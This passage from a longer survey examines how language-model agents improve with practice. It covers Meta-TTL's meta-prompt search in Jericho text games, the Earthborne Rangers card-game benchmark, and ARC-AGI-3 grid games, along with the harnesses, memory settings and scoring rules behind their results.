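An early failure lowers the score less than a late one. A player that dies in the cellar in the first episode and wins the next five scores 20/21, or 0.95. If it wins the first five and dies in the last, it scores 15/21, or 0.71. The weights therefore favour experimenting early and playing safe at the end. Sun and colleagues, who count only the last four episodes, warn that trying new actions that late can lower the result.

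A player that earns 70 points every time scores 0.70 without learning anything, so *W* is evidence of learning only when compared with the score of a player that doesn't adapt.

### A balanced score for choosing the meta-prompt

Some games are much easier to improve at than others, and a plain average of *W* would favour a meta-prompt that suits only the easiest. The program therefore measures how unusual each result is for its game:

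*z_g* = (*s_g* − *μ_g*) / *σ_g*

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *s_g* is the value of *W* that a meta-prompt reaches in game *g*.
- *μ_g* is the mean of the values that meta-prompts have reached in that game during the search.
- *σ_g* is the standard deviation of those values.

The balanced score is the average of *z_g* over the games. Lou and colleagues give an example from the first version, with two candidates here called A and B:

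| | Detective | Zork I | Temple | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all candidates | 0.554 | 0.145 | 0.197 | |
| Standard deviation | 0.108 | 0.013 | 0.019 | |
| *W* of candidate A | 0.783 | 0.131 | 0.199 | 0.371 |
| *W* of candidate B | 0.675 | 0.161 | 0.207 | 0.348 |
| *z* of candidate A | +2.12 | −1.04 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| *z* of candidate B | +1.13 | +1.27 | +0.48 | +0.96 |

Candidate A has the higher plain average because of *Detective*, but it does worse than the typical candidate in *Zork I*. Candidate B is above average in all three games, so the program chooses B.

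The adjustment can give too much weight to small differences. B's lead of 0.03 in *Zork I* is only about ten of the 350 points, yet it counts for more than A's much larger lead in *Detective*. With one session per game, a few lucky points in a game where scores hardly vary could determine whether A or B is chosen.

### Results in Jericho

In the revised experiments, Meta-TTL scored 0.396 on the games used to train the meta-prompt. EvoTest, the next-best method, scored 0.323, an actor that never adapts scored 0.195, and Reflexion scored 0.173. On held-out games, which were not used in the search, Meta-TTL scored 0.414 and the next-best method scored 0.325, so Meta-TTL's lead was no smaller there.

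The reflector is a different model from the actor, so Meta-TTL might beat a lone actor only because a second model advises the actor. The proper control is the same pair of models with an unoptimised meta-prompt. Lou and colleagues report this control in a further experiment, which uses GLM-5.3-Flash as the reflector and a meta-prompt trained for it. Another competing method, Agent Workflow Memory, extracts reusable procedures from past attempts and adds them to the prompt.

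| Method | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised reflector | 0.215 | 0.274 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 0.246 | 0.320 |
| EvoTest | 0.295 | 0.323 |
| Meta-TTL | 0.379 | 0.371 |

Improving the meta-prompt added 0.164 on the training games and 0.097 on the held-out games. Simply having a second model can't explain either gain.

However, the control is weak. In the first version, the unoptimised meta-prompt was a single generic sentence asking for an analysis of the game and feedback. The first successful change told the reflector that the game restarts and that the actor has about 50 turns, and added some details of the game. This raised the validation score from 0.188 to 0.318, more than half of the total improvement, but a person could quickly have written the first two additions. EvoTest is a better test of what careful human instructions can do, because He and colleagues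 wrote detailed ones for its evolver. With this reflector, Meta-TTL's lead over EvoTest on the held-out games is only about 0.05.

#### Facts in the first meta-prompt

The first version shows how a meta-prompt can do well on its training games without a general skill. These are the average points per episode with GPT-5 as the reflector:

| Game | No adaptation | Reflexion | Unoptimised reflector | Meta-TTL |
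|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective (training) | 91.7 | 100.7 | 107.9 | 270.5 |
| Zork I (training) | 38.5 | 41.4 | 38.7 | 53.7 |
| Temple (training) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 8.1 |
| Balances (held out) | 7.0 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| Library (held out) | 4.0 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Zork III (held out) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The most striking result is in *Detective*, but by the end of the search the meta-prompt contained 31 lines of facts about that game, including a map and the actions that score points. It also had 18 lines about *Temple* and 10 about *Zork I*. In *Temple*, the player has to climb a character called Charles to get a key. After one episode, GPT-5's feedback to the actor was that it had missed "CLIMB CHARLES for the iron key". That command was already in the meta-prompt, so GPT-5 only had to recognise the game and pass on the answer, though Lou and colleagues present the feedback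 as the diagnosis of an obstacle that isn't obvious.

The meta-prompts included facts about particular games, which is the same problem as the reflector that always writes "light the lamp". The search partly fixed this by itself. Early meta-prompts treated every game as *Detective*, but the seventh round added a rule to identify the game first and ignore facts about any other. The rule stopped those facts from doing harm in other games, but they still inflated the scores on the training games. Compared with the unoptimised reflector, the weighted score rose by 0.23 on the training games but by only 0.05 on the held-out ones.

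Much more of the gain carried over in the revised version, where a model sets such facts aside before proposing a change. The held-out gain with GLM-5.3-Flash was about three fifths of the training gain, compared with about a fifth for GPT-5 in the first version. The two versions also differ in other ways, including the reflector, so separating facts from strategy may not fully explain the difference.

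### What the learned meta-prompt changes

In *Balances*, a held-out game, the player copies spells from scrolls into a book and has to memorise each one before casting it. In one session with the revised method, the reflector's guidance was a numbered list of commands that started from the beginning of the game. The actor scored 10 points in the first episode, 15 in each of the next three, 20 in the fifth and 25 in the last.

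In the first episode, the actor earned ten points by examining some furniture and oats, then wandered about. It had also copied a spell that makes an animal sprout wings. The reflector put the two scoring commands at the top of the list and added, as an experiment, casting the spell on a nearby horse and riding it. The horse carried the actor over a chasm to a cave, which earned another five points.

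The cave contains a pair of scales with coins on them, and a player who takes the coins can't leave. The reflector first suggested adding the actor's own silver coin to the left side, which failed. It then suggested casting a spell called urbzig on the scales, which the game also rejected. Because the actor had followed the instructions exactly, the reflector dropped the idea.

The left side of the scales had become lighter when the actor copied a scroll lying there, but the extra coin then made it too heavy. After going back to the record of this, the reflector concluded that the actor should replace a bronze coin on that side with the silver one. This balanced the scales in episode 5. The actor also cast urbzig on a snake, turning it into daffodils, and took the cube the snake had been guarding.

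For the last episode, the reflector suggested casting the wing spell on a tortoise and riding it, or trying a footpath if that failed. The tortoise flew away without the actor but left behind a scroll worth five points.

Lou and colleagues identify three habits in sessions like this one:

- The reflector distinguishes bad advice from advice that the actor ignored. If the actor disobeyed, the remedy is to make the instruction shorter or more prominent. If it obeyed and failed, the idea itself needs to change.
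- It keeps a fact together with the situation in which the game confirmed it. Urbzig works on the snake, which doesn't mean that it works on dangerous objects in general or on the scales.
- It explores by small changes. Each list repeats the commands known to earn points before it adds something new, so the two wrong guesses about the scales cost no points.

The meta-prompt trained with GLM-5.3-Flash contains similar instructions. It requires the reflector to separate hypotheses from facts and to choose one main experiment per episode, with at most one simple fallback. The search therefore produced much the same advice with two different reflectors. A single session can't show which of the three habits matters most, and the third depends on the game restarting in exactly the same state.

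### Websites and customer service

Lou and colleagues also tested Meta-TTL on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on simulated websites. In the revised version, the actor has up to three attempts at each task, and the reflector receives the result and a brief explanation after each one. With GLM-5.3-Flash as the reflector, Meta-TTL scored 0.750 on the types of site used in training, compared with 0.622 for the unoptimised reflector. On held-out sites, the scores were 0.820 and 0.767. Relative to the starting scores, these gains are smaller than those in the games.

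When Lou and colleagues tested the first version, they suggested a reason for the smaller gains on website tasks. A Jericho game awards points along the way, so a slightly better meta-prompt usually produces a slightly better score. A website task is either completed or not, and most sessions consist entirely of successes or entirely of failures, so the scores give the search little information about which meta-prompts are better.

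The first version also reports how well the lessons transferred to other sites. After training on a shop, a map and the programming site GitLab, all three reflectors did better on the shop's administration pages, which resemble the shop. On a discussion forum, Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.04, while GPT-5 and GLM-5 did not improve.

A higher score doesn't always mean the reflector has found a reusable lesson. In one task, the actor had to add up a customer's spending for November 2022, with a discount on one order. It counted only one order on the first attempt and ran out of actions on the second. The reflector then wrote the finished calculation into the prompt, and the actor submitted "$359.55". The third episode counts as a success, but that calculation wouldn't help with another customer.

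A better lesson came from a customer-service session in *τ²*-bench, where the actor talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to change records. The customer wanted to move a basic economy booking to a nonstop flight, which the airline's rules allow only after an upgrade. The actor upgraded the booking and the customer approved the flight change, but the actor then asked for confirmation again. The customer said yes and ended the conversation before the actor could make the change, so the attempt failed.

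The reflector added a rule to make a change as soon as the customer has approved it and the policy allows it. The next two attempts succeeded, for a weighted score of (0 + 2 + 3) / 6, or 0.83. Before keeping the rule, the reflector checked that the actor had followed it and that the database was now correct. The rule contains no names or flight numbers, so it could help with other customers.

### GEPA, weight training and the cost

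Lou and colleagues also used GEPA, which tests rewritten prompts on small batches of tasks, to produce a meta-prompt for Jericho. The resulting meta-prompt is mostly a guide to *Detective*. It lists the rooms that kill the player, the exact words for shooting a man with the pistol, and a route that earns 330 of the 360 points. Nearly all of this is useless to a reflector working on *Balances*. This illustrates why Meta-TTL's revised search separates facts from strategy and why a search needs validation tasks that differ from one another.

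The comparison of scores with GEPA and with reflectors trained by GRPO is weaker evidence about the methods, because it uses the small Qwen3-4B as the reflector and most of the scores are below what an actor without any adaptation scored in the main experiment. If the sessions are comparable in length, a reflector of that size may lower the actor's scores whichever method is used to improve it.

In another comparison, the rivals change the actor's weights between episodes. Lou and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as both actor and reflector, with the meta-prompt from their main experiments, and set up three forms of weight training:

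- Online fine-tuning trains the actor to repeat moves that led to further points, taken from episodes at least as good as its best so far.
- Online GRPO updates the actor by reinforcement learning after each episode.
- The third method fine-tunes in the same way but first uses the training games to find starting weights from which the actor adapts quickly.

A session has only three episodes of at most 30 steps, so fine-tuning has at most 60 moves to learn from before the last episode, and fewer after the bad ones are removed. This tests how fast a method adapts, but doesn't show which method would be ahead after the 50 episodes that He et al. allowed.

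Prompt revision needs no access to the weights, but the search still takes a lot of time and computation. With GPT-5, the first version of the search took 26 rounds and about 27 hours. Each round used two sessions on one game, and each of the 16 proposals that passed this first test needed three more sessions. Including the three sessions at the start, the search used 103 sessions, or 618 episodes and up to about 31,000 commands. The revised search runs the old meta-prompt again each round, so it needs seven sessions per round if there are three validation games.

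Once the search is over, a new game requires only one call to the reflector between episodes. The search is worthwhile if the same meta-prompt will serve many tasks and the agent can replay the training tasks freely. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* examines the harder case in which a reflector has to improve while the agent encounters each task only once.

### How general is the skill?

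Lou and colleagues trained a separate meta-prompt for each benchmark, so the held-out tests measure transfer between text games or between websites, but not from games to the web. The meta-prompts suggest that such transfer would be difficult, because their advice conflicts. In the first version, the Jericho meta-prompt required the reflector to write a script of the first 15 to 25 commands, while the customer-service one warns against prescribing a fixed sequence of actions because the customer may phrase things differently next time. Some habits may still be common to both kinds of task, since the customer-service meta-prompt and the later Jericho one trained with GLM-5.3-Flash both require the reflector to check whether the actor obeyed.

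Three training games are also very few. Xu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for tuning an optimiser on sample tasks. If the training and test tasks come from the same distribution, the tuned optimiser should, with probability 1 − *δ*, do almost as well as the best possible one, and the part of the shortfall due to limited training is at most

√(2 log(6/*δ*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of training tasks and the largest possible loss is 1. With three tasks and *δ* = 0.05, this comes to about 1.8, which guarantees nothing. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 960 tasks. Even that is optimistic, because the formula ignores how many candidates the search tries. The case for Meta-TTL's generality therefore rests on the held-out results alone.

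Those results come from games in the Jericho suite, which had been public for years when GPT-5 appeared, so the model's training data may have included text about *Balances* or *Zork III*. The wrong guesses about the scales suggest that GPT-5 couldn't reproduce a walkthrough of *Balances*. The unoptimised reflector has the same knowledge of the games, so recall can explain Meta-TTL's lead only if the learned meta-prompt elicits more of that knowledge. That is possible, since the first version began by telling the reflector to identify the game. Testing on new games would settle the question. *AgentOdyssey* (2026) generates text games for testing agents that learn during use, and the main quests of the six games in its evaluation average almost 20 stages.

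It is also unclear whether the gains would last beyond six episodes, or hold in games that play out differently each time. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had four self-revising agents, including EvoTest but not Meta-TTL, play 128 episodes each of Four in a Row, a small version of Othello and a game about trapping a cat. The agents' moves sometimes improved for a while and then got worse, whereas the typical human player chose better moves within the first ten games. The agents often wrote down sound principles, such as checking for threats, but didn't reliably apply them when choosing a move.

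In Jericho, Meta-TTL can avoid this problem because the reflector can turn a principle into commands for the actor to type. In a game against an opponent, the replies vary, so a fixed list of commands would soon stop working. The reflector would have to write advice that the actor can apply to positions neither has seen.

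## Do models get better with practice at games they do not know?

A model may have read about *Zork* or *Balances* before it plays, so improvement in those games can come from memory as well as practice. Two benchmarks from 2026 avoid most of this problem by using games that are obscure or secret. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether a model improves when it plays the same part of a little-known card game ten or more times. *ARC-AGI-3*, by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a model one play of each game without instructions, to test whether it can learn the rules as it plays.

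### Thirty plays without progress

*Earthborne Rangers* is a board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. In the benchmark, one episode covers the first five days of the campaign, which take an experienced human player two to four hours. The model types its moves and can complete up to 21 objectives, such as finishing a mission or unlocking a reward. It has the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but must discover the objectives itself.

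An episode is so long that the harness has to replace the history with a summary several times. The model can also keep a folder of notes, which is its only reliable way to preserve a specific fact.

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported the first results on 1 July 2026. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played the game up to 30 times in a row, knowing that only the last fifth of their plays would count. Their scores stayed flat and far below an experienced human player's score of 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 outscored GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher.

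The models never mastered fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue takes cards off the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so a tired player loses both time and useful cards.

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

These figures fit the formula 24 / (1 + fatigue), as they would if the player also used up one card a round from a deck of 24. An expert therefore gets about twice as many rounds to pursue objectives as the models do. The models tended to pursue an objective without dealing with nearby animals and obstacles that wore them down.

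The models also explored little. Players build their deck before each play, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. There are 32 basic types of deck, so a player with 24 practice plays could try most of them, but the models used their most-used type in at least half of their practice plays, and in some cases in all of them. Claude Opus 4.8 tried a fifth to a quarter as many decks as the older GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended its last four practice plays as fast as it could to reach the plays that counted. Reflexion similarly settled on a mediocre route in Li and colleagues' maze.

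Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide, which recommended a particular deck and listed steps to follow, helped more. This resembles the results in Jericho, where an actor could use a list of commands more easily than a principle.

### How much does practice add?

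A model's scores over ten plays can be misleading, because a model that knows its early plays don't count may experiment and score badly in them. Its later scores would then look like improvement even if it had learned nothing. On 27 July, Epoch AI therefore introduced a learning score that compares separate runs:

*L* = *B*₁₀ − *B*₂

Here *B*₁₀ is the better of the last two scores in a run of ten plays. *B*₂ is the better score in a run of two plays, in which the model is told to score as high as possible right away. If a model completes 9 and 11 objectives in its last two plays of ten, and 7 and 8 in the two-play run, its learning score is 11 − 8 = 3. Picking the better of two plays inflates both numbers by a similar amount, so it is less of a problem than picking the best of ten prompts was in In-context Training.

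Models can take notes in the short run too, so the learning score measures the value of eight more practice plays rather than the value of notes. At the end of July, the models' learning scores were either indistinguishable from zero or negative. A negative score means a model did worse after more practice, as it might if it followed bad notes.

#### The human study

From mid-July to mid-August, Epoch AI had 15 people play under conditions that matched the models' as closely as it could manage, and 13 stayed long enough to be counted. They used a text interface to the same game engine and had up to ten plays. They earned $30 an hour, with a bonus of 25 per cent for reaching 10 objectives, described as "better than AI", or 50 per cent for reaching 15. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

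A person can't forget the game and start a separate two-play run, so the researchers compared each person's last two plays with their first two. This could overstate how much people learned, since they knew their first plays wouldn't count, but the transcripts showed them trying in earnest from the start. The participants came from the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and some already knew the game, so their average isn't a typical beginner's.

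#### The outside audit

Generality Labs, an auditing organisation hired by Epoch AI, reviewed the first version of the benchmark in July. It called the game "extremely well constructed" but found that the set-up made it hard for models to show what they could learn. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before each compaction and giving them many more plays.

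Epoch AI declined to add the warnings or the forced reorganisation because it wants to measure how well a model manages its own notes. It did try runs of 18 plays, but dropped them in September because the extra plays cost a lot and changed little. The auditors wanted to know how much a model could learn with good support, while the benchmark measures how much it learns with very little support. A model with a low learning score might therefore learn more in a better harness, as Epoch AI accepts.

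### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, scored far higher than any earlier model. It had found that one card let it skip much of the game's travel and fatigue management. Earlier models had played the card without making full use of it, but the best human player had used the same approach.

On 22 September Epoch AI removed the card from the game to measure broad learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Several other leading models scored about the same without the card, so the ban probably didn't make their older scores unfair. Since Astra's release, frontier models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

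Finding a powerful card through practice is a valid kind of learning, and the ban removes it from the test. But a player can also find such a card by reading the card list carefully before the first play. Astra's high score therefore doesn't show that it learned from experience, and the comparison between ten plays and two is still necessary.

By October, that comparison had begun to show learning. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten plays than with two in one experimental setting, and other frontier models gained 2 to 3. Small gains should be treated with some caution because the standard experiments now use five runs. If a model's results had a standard deviation of 3 objectives across runs, for example, the difference between two averages of five runs would have a standard error of 1.9. Luck could then easily produce a gain of 2, but would be much less likely to produce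 a gain of 5.

In early December these were still the latest published learning scores. The benchmark's public charts show newer models' total scores, but these don't measure how much a model gained from practice.

### Grid games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. Each shows a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A language model receives the grid as text, with a number for each cell. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The games have no story or stated goal, so they are text games only in the broad sense that symbols describe their world.

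The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new rules. A model must therefore apply a lesson from one level to a new layout. This is level 2 of the five levels of generalisation, but it happens within a single play of the game.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for similarity between games, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as separate programs for the two.

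Of the games, 25 are public. Another 55, called the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models, and the remaining 55 are for a competition. The private games are harder and have different rules, so public and private scores aren't comparable.

#### The action-efficiency score

Completing a level isn't enough for full marks. The player must also do it in about as few actions as a person. The score for one level is

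*S* = min(1.15, *h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is the human baseline, a mid-range action count among the people who completed the level on their first attempt. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Only actions in the game count, so a model can think or run code for any length of time without losing points.

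Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth, which earns 0.25, and fails the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 per cent. A cap also prevents a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very efficiently.

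momom2 objects that squaring the ratio penalises slow players without good reason, and that the human baseline is noisy. The score is then most informative for models that already play about as well as people. A model that completed levels very slowly would score close to one that completed none, so a low score gives little idea of how much a model learned.

The foundation kept a game only if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. A game can therefore count as "solvable by humans" even if the average person doesn't get full marks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

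### From half a per cent to 100 per cent

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private games, at 0.50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10. For comparison, a model that matched the baseline on only the first of six levels in every game would have scored 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. On 2 September, GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent.

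That last figure needs an explanation, because ARC Prize now tests models in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's own developer. These preserve the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read, and compact long histories. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference is large:

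| Reasoning effort | Own notes (%) | Cost | Preserved reasoning (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

Astra did much better when it thought for longer before each move if it had only its own notes, but the extra thinking made almost no difference when its reasoning was preserved. More thinking can evidently make up for some of the lost information, perhaps because the model works out the game again or writes better notes. Thinking for longer also cost less, because the model needed fewer moves.

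ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Astra wrote the rules of a game as short logical statements and invented its own notation to track the game's state and plan moves.

ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 per cent, but that it scored only 70.3 per cent with its own notes. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the Standard harness. The table combines these figures with ARC Prize's own lists.

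| Model | Own notes (%) | Preserved reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |

(The list doesn't name the harness for Fable's 97.7 per cent, but it must be the Provider Adapter, since the model scored 81.2 in the other one.)

All four models score within three points of one another when their reasoning is preserved, but they are more than 30 points apart when they have only their own notes. So the Standard harness tests note-taking as well as play.

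In November, one recent model, Inkling 2 Small, scored only 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, although it scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-1 is an older set of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few finished examples.

### Two settings that tripled a score

OpenAI had already noticed the effect of memory in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. Its researchers read the transcripts and found two problems with the official harness.

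The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. The sixth level of one public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of a level before reaching the end.

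OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction. With these changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it generated about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level in the official harness.

The experiment measured both changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI also sells the service that provides these settings and recommends it to its customers. But ARC Prize's later tests of GPT-6 Astra found an even larger gap, so there is little reason to doubt that the settings matter.

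Sol scored 13.3 per cent, but it lost its reasoning after each move, and a person would also struggle with these games under that condition. The score is therefore weak evidence about whether Sol could learn a game's rules under normal conditions. It does show that Sol couldn't write notes good enough to replace the lost reasoning.

But more history isn't always better. Epoch AI compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction only when the context was about 90 per cent full. In the card game, the earlier compaction raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points and Claude Opus 5's by 4.3, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Sol's score hardly changed. One objective is worth 4.8 points, so a setting unrelated to the game could raise or lower a score by more than two objectives.

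### Writing the rules as a program

MC-DML could plan in Jericho because it had a copy of the game that it could rewind. An ARC-AGI-3 player has no such copy, but it can try to write one. A harness called Schema has the model do this in roughly the following way:

1. The model tries some actions, and the harness records what happens.
2. The model writes code that turns the grid of numbers into objects, quantities and relations, such as the position of a block.
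3. It writes the game's rules as a program that predicts how each action will change them.
4. The harness runs the program on the recorded moves. If any prediction is wrong, the model corrects its program.
5. The model tries out plans in the program, then plays a promising one in the real game. If the game behaves differently from the program, it returns to the earlier steps.

Suppose the program has a rule that a block slides until it hits a wall, but in one recorded move the block stopped in an open space. The model could add an exception to the rule. Or it could change its description of the state, perhaps to include a counter at the edge of the grid that limits how far the block moves. Schema's developers compare this choice to one in physics. Lorentz kept the aether, the supposed medium of light, and patched the rules, while Einstein removed the aether from the description of the world.

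Schema reached 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to figures quoted by westurner. For these scores, the harness first ran each game with Opus 4.8, or with Sol at a lower effort. If the score was below 80, it ran the game again with Fable 5, or with Sol at maximum effort, and kept the better result. This rule raises the average score even if the second setup is no better on average than the first.

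Writing a correct copy of a game, as the model does with Schema, is a form of learning even though the result is a program, because the model has to work out the rules from a small number of real actions. Some critics argue that Schema still defeats the purpose of the test, because the model runs code on its own copy instead of reasoning about what it sees. The scoring does favour the method, since it doesn't count moves made in the copy. Schema's advantage could be smaller in jobs where computing time is expensive.

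ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists three other harnesses from July 2026 that use the same idea and scored at least 99 per cent on the public games. Two, Tycho and baseline1, can write the rules as a program and plan with it. The third, Retrodict, requires the model's hypotheses to account for everything recorded so far before the model takes more actions. But Polyphony Agent, which also builds up a checked program for each game, scored only 19.8 per cent.

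A harness can also score highly without a program. Strands Agents reports that one that keeps the history in an outside log and retrieves only the relevant parts scored about as well as Schema, with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. An early version of this approach, the Read-Grep-Bash Agent, scored 50.2 per cent on the public games in March, when the best official score on the private games was 0.50 per cent.

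### Is the skill in the model, its memory or the harness?

GPT-5.6 Sol's gains seem to come from the harness. The same model scored 13.3 per cent on the public games in the official harness, 38.3 per cent with its reasoning preserved and 95.35 per cent in Schema. Schema supplied a working method and a reliable memory but did not supply the rules of the games, so most of the knowledge needed to write and test a program must have been in the model already.

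But better models also do better in the same harness. An early version of baseline1 scored 41 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 58 per cent with GPT-5.5. The comparison between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, separates the effects of model and memory more clearly:

| Model and games | Own notes (%) | Preserved reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | 62.7 | 98.6 |

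Preserving the reasoning added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra, the newer model, added 49 points with notes alone and 60 with preserved reasoning, even though Astra played the harder games. Changing the model therefore raised the score more than preserving the reasoning did, but Astra came close to the maximum score only with preserved reasoning.

Memory and skill are also hard to separate, because keeping good notes is itself a skill. Several successful harnesses make the model distinguish confirmed facts from guesses. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests its guesses with short batches of actions. It then records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in separate files, which remain available when its context is full.

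Frieder's agent uses an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run without internet access on a single graphics processor. It scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, and its weights are not updated on the test games. A much weaker model than Astra can therefore learn many of these games if it has a harness designed for them. Frieder credits the combination of many design and training choices. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the competition with a final score of 72.56 per cent and that the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

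Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that rewrites its own instructions, memory and skills as it plays. The agent records how well the evidence supports each rule it remembers, so that a guess doesn't dominate later decisions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored 20.5 per cent on the public games. The same model's official score on the harder private games was 0.40 per cent, so the method probably helped, but far less than program-writing harnesses helped other models.

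#### Can people put the skill into the harness?

A harness can also contain its designers' knowledge of the games. To show this, the ARC Prize Foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves. The foundation's official tests therefore exclude harnesses built specially for the benchmark.

The foundation also argues that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games. It had researchers build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0 on another, BP35. However, TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had used, so the example shows that a harness can help a great deal with one unfamiliar game and not at all with another.

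Useful methods can also move from the harness into the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became part of how o1 worked. The same seems to have happened with describing a game in symbols and rules. In July, Schema's users had to make a model do this, but by September GPT-6 Astra did it without a special harness.

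Astra may also have practised on similar games in training. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising their solutions, but developers can still train it on many invented games of the same kind. The foundation suspects that models had similar training for its older puzzles. Gemini 3 correctly wrote "Green (3)" in its reasoning about one of them, although nothing in the prompt linked 3 to green. If developers also trained models on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, the high scores would still reflect learning during play, because each private game has its own rules. But they would be weaker evidence that models can learn an unfamiliar kind of game.

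### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

A model can learn well within one play of a game without improving over repeated plays. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, while learning scores in the card game were around zero or below.

The main difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 is that the player doesn't know the rules. Once a model has found them, it can plan a solution because the levels are small, and a program can do much of the planning. The game also confirms success at once by moving on to the next level. In *Earthborne Rangers*, the model has the rulebook from the start, and the difficulty is using it well. Epoch AI let some models run code in its early experiments and tried the coding harnesses Claude Code and Codex, but neither improved scores much.

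It is also harder to learn from the card game. A game lasts for hours, and a weak deck, careless tactics or an unlucky card could each explain a poor result. To tell these apart, the player has to try different decks, which the models rarely did in July. In September, Epoch AI added a version to help them explore, in which a lead agent can send up to four others to play separate practice games.

Neither benchmark tests whether practice at one unfamiliar game makes a model quicker to learn the next. One entry on the ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard, Vision - Continual Learning v1, carries trained weights from game to game, and it scored 63.1 per cent on the public games. To find out whether the earlier games helped, an experimenter would have to rerun the agent with its weights reset before each game and compare how many actions the two runs needed in the last few games.

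## Do these skills carry over to work outside games?

A reflector that can revise prompts for *Zork* might also do so for office work, since the loop of acting, reading the transcript and rewriting the prompt doesn't depend on the task being a game. This method has worked well outside games when the tasks resemble one another. Whether practice on games makes a model better at other work is a separate question, and the evidence is more mixed. Most of it comes from training the weights of small models, not from revising prompts.

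### Revising prompts for apps, accounts and questions

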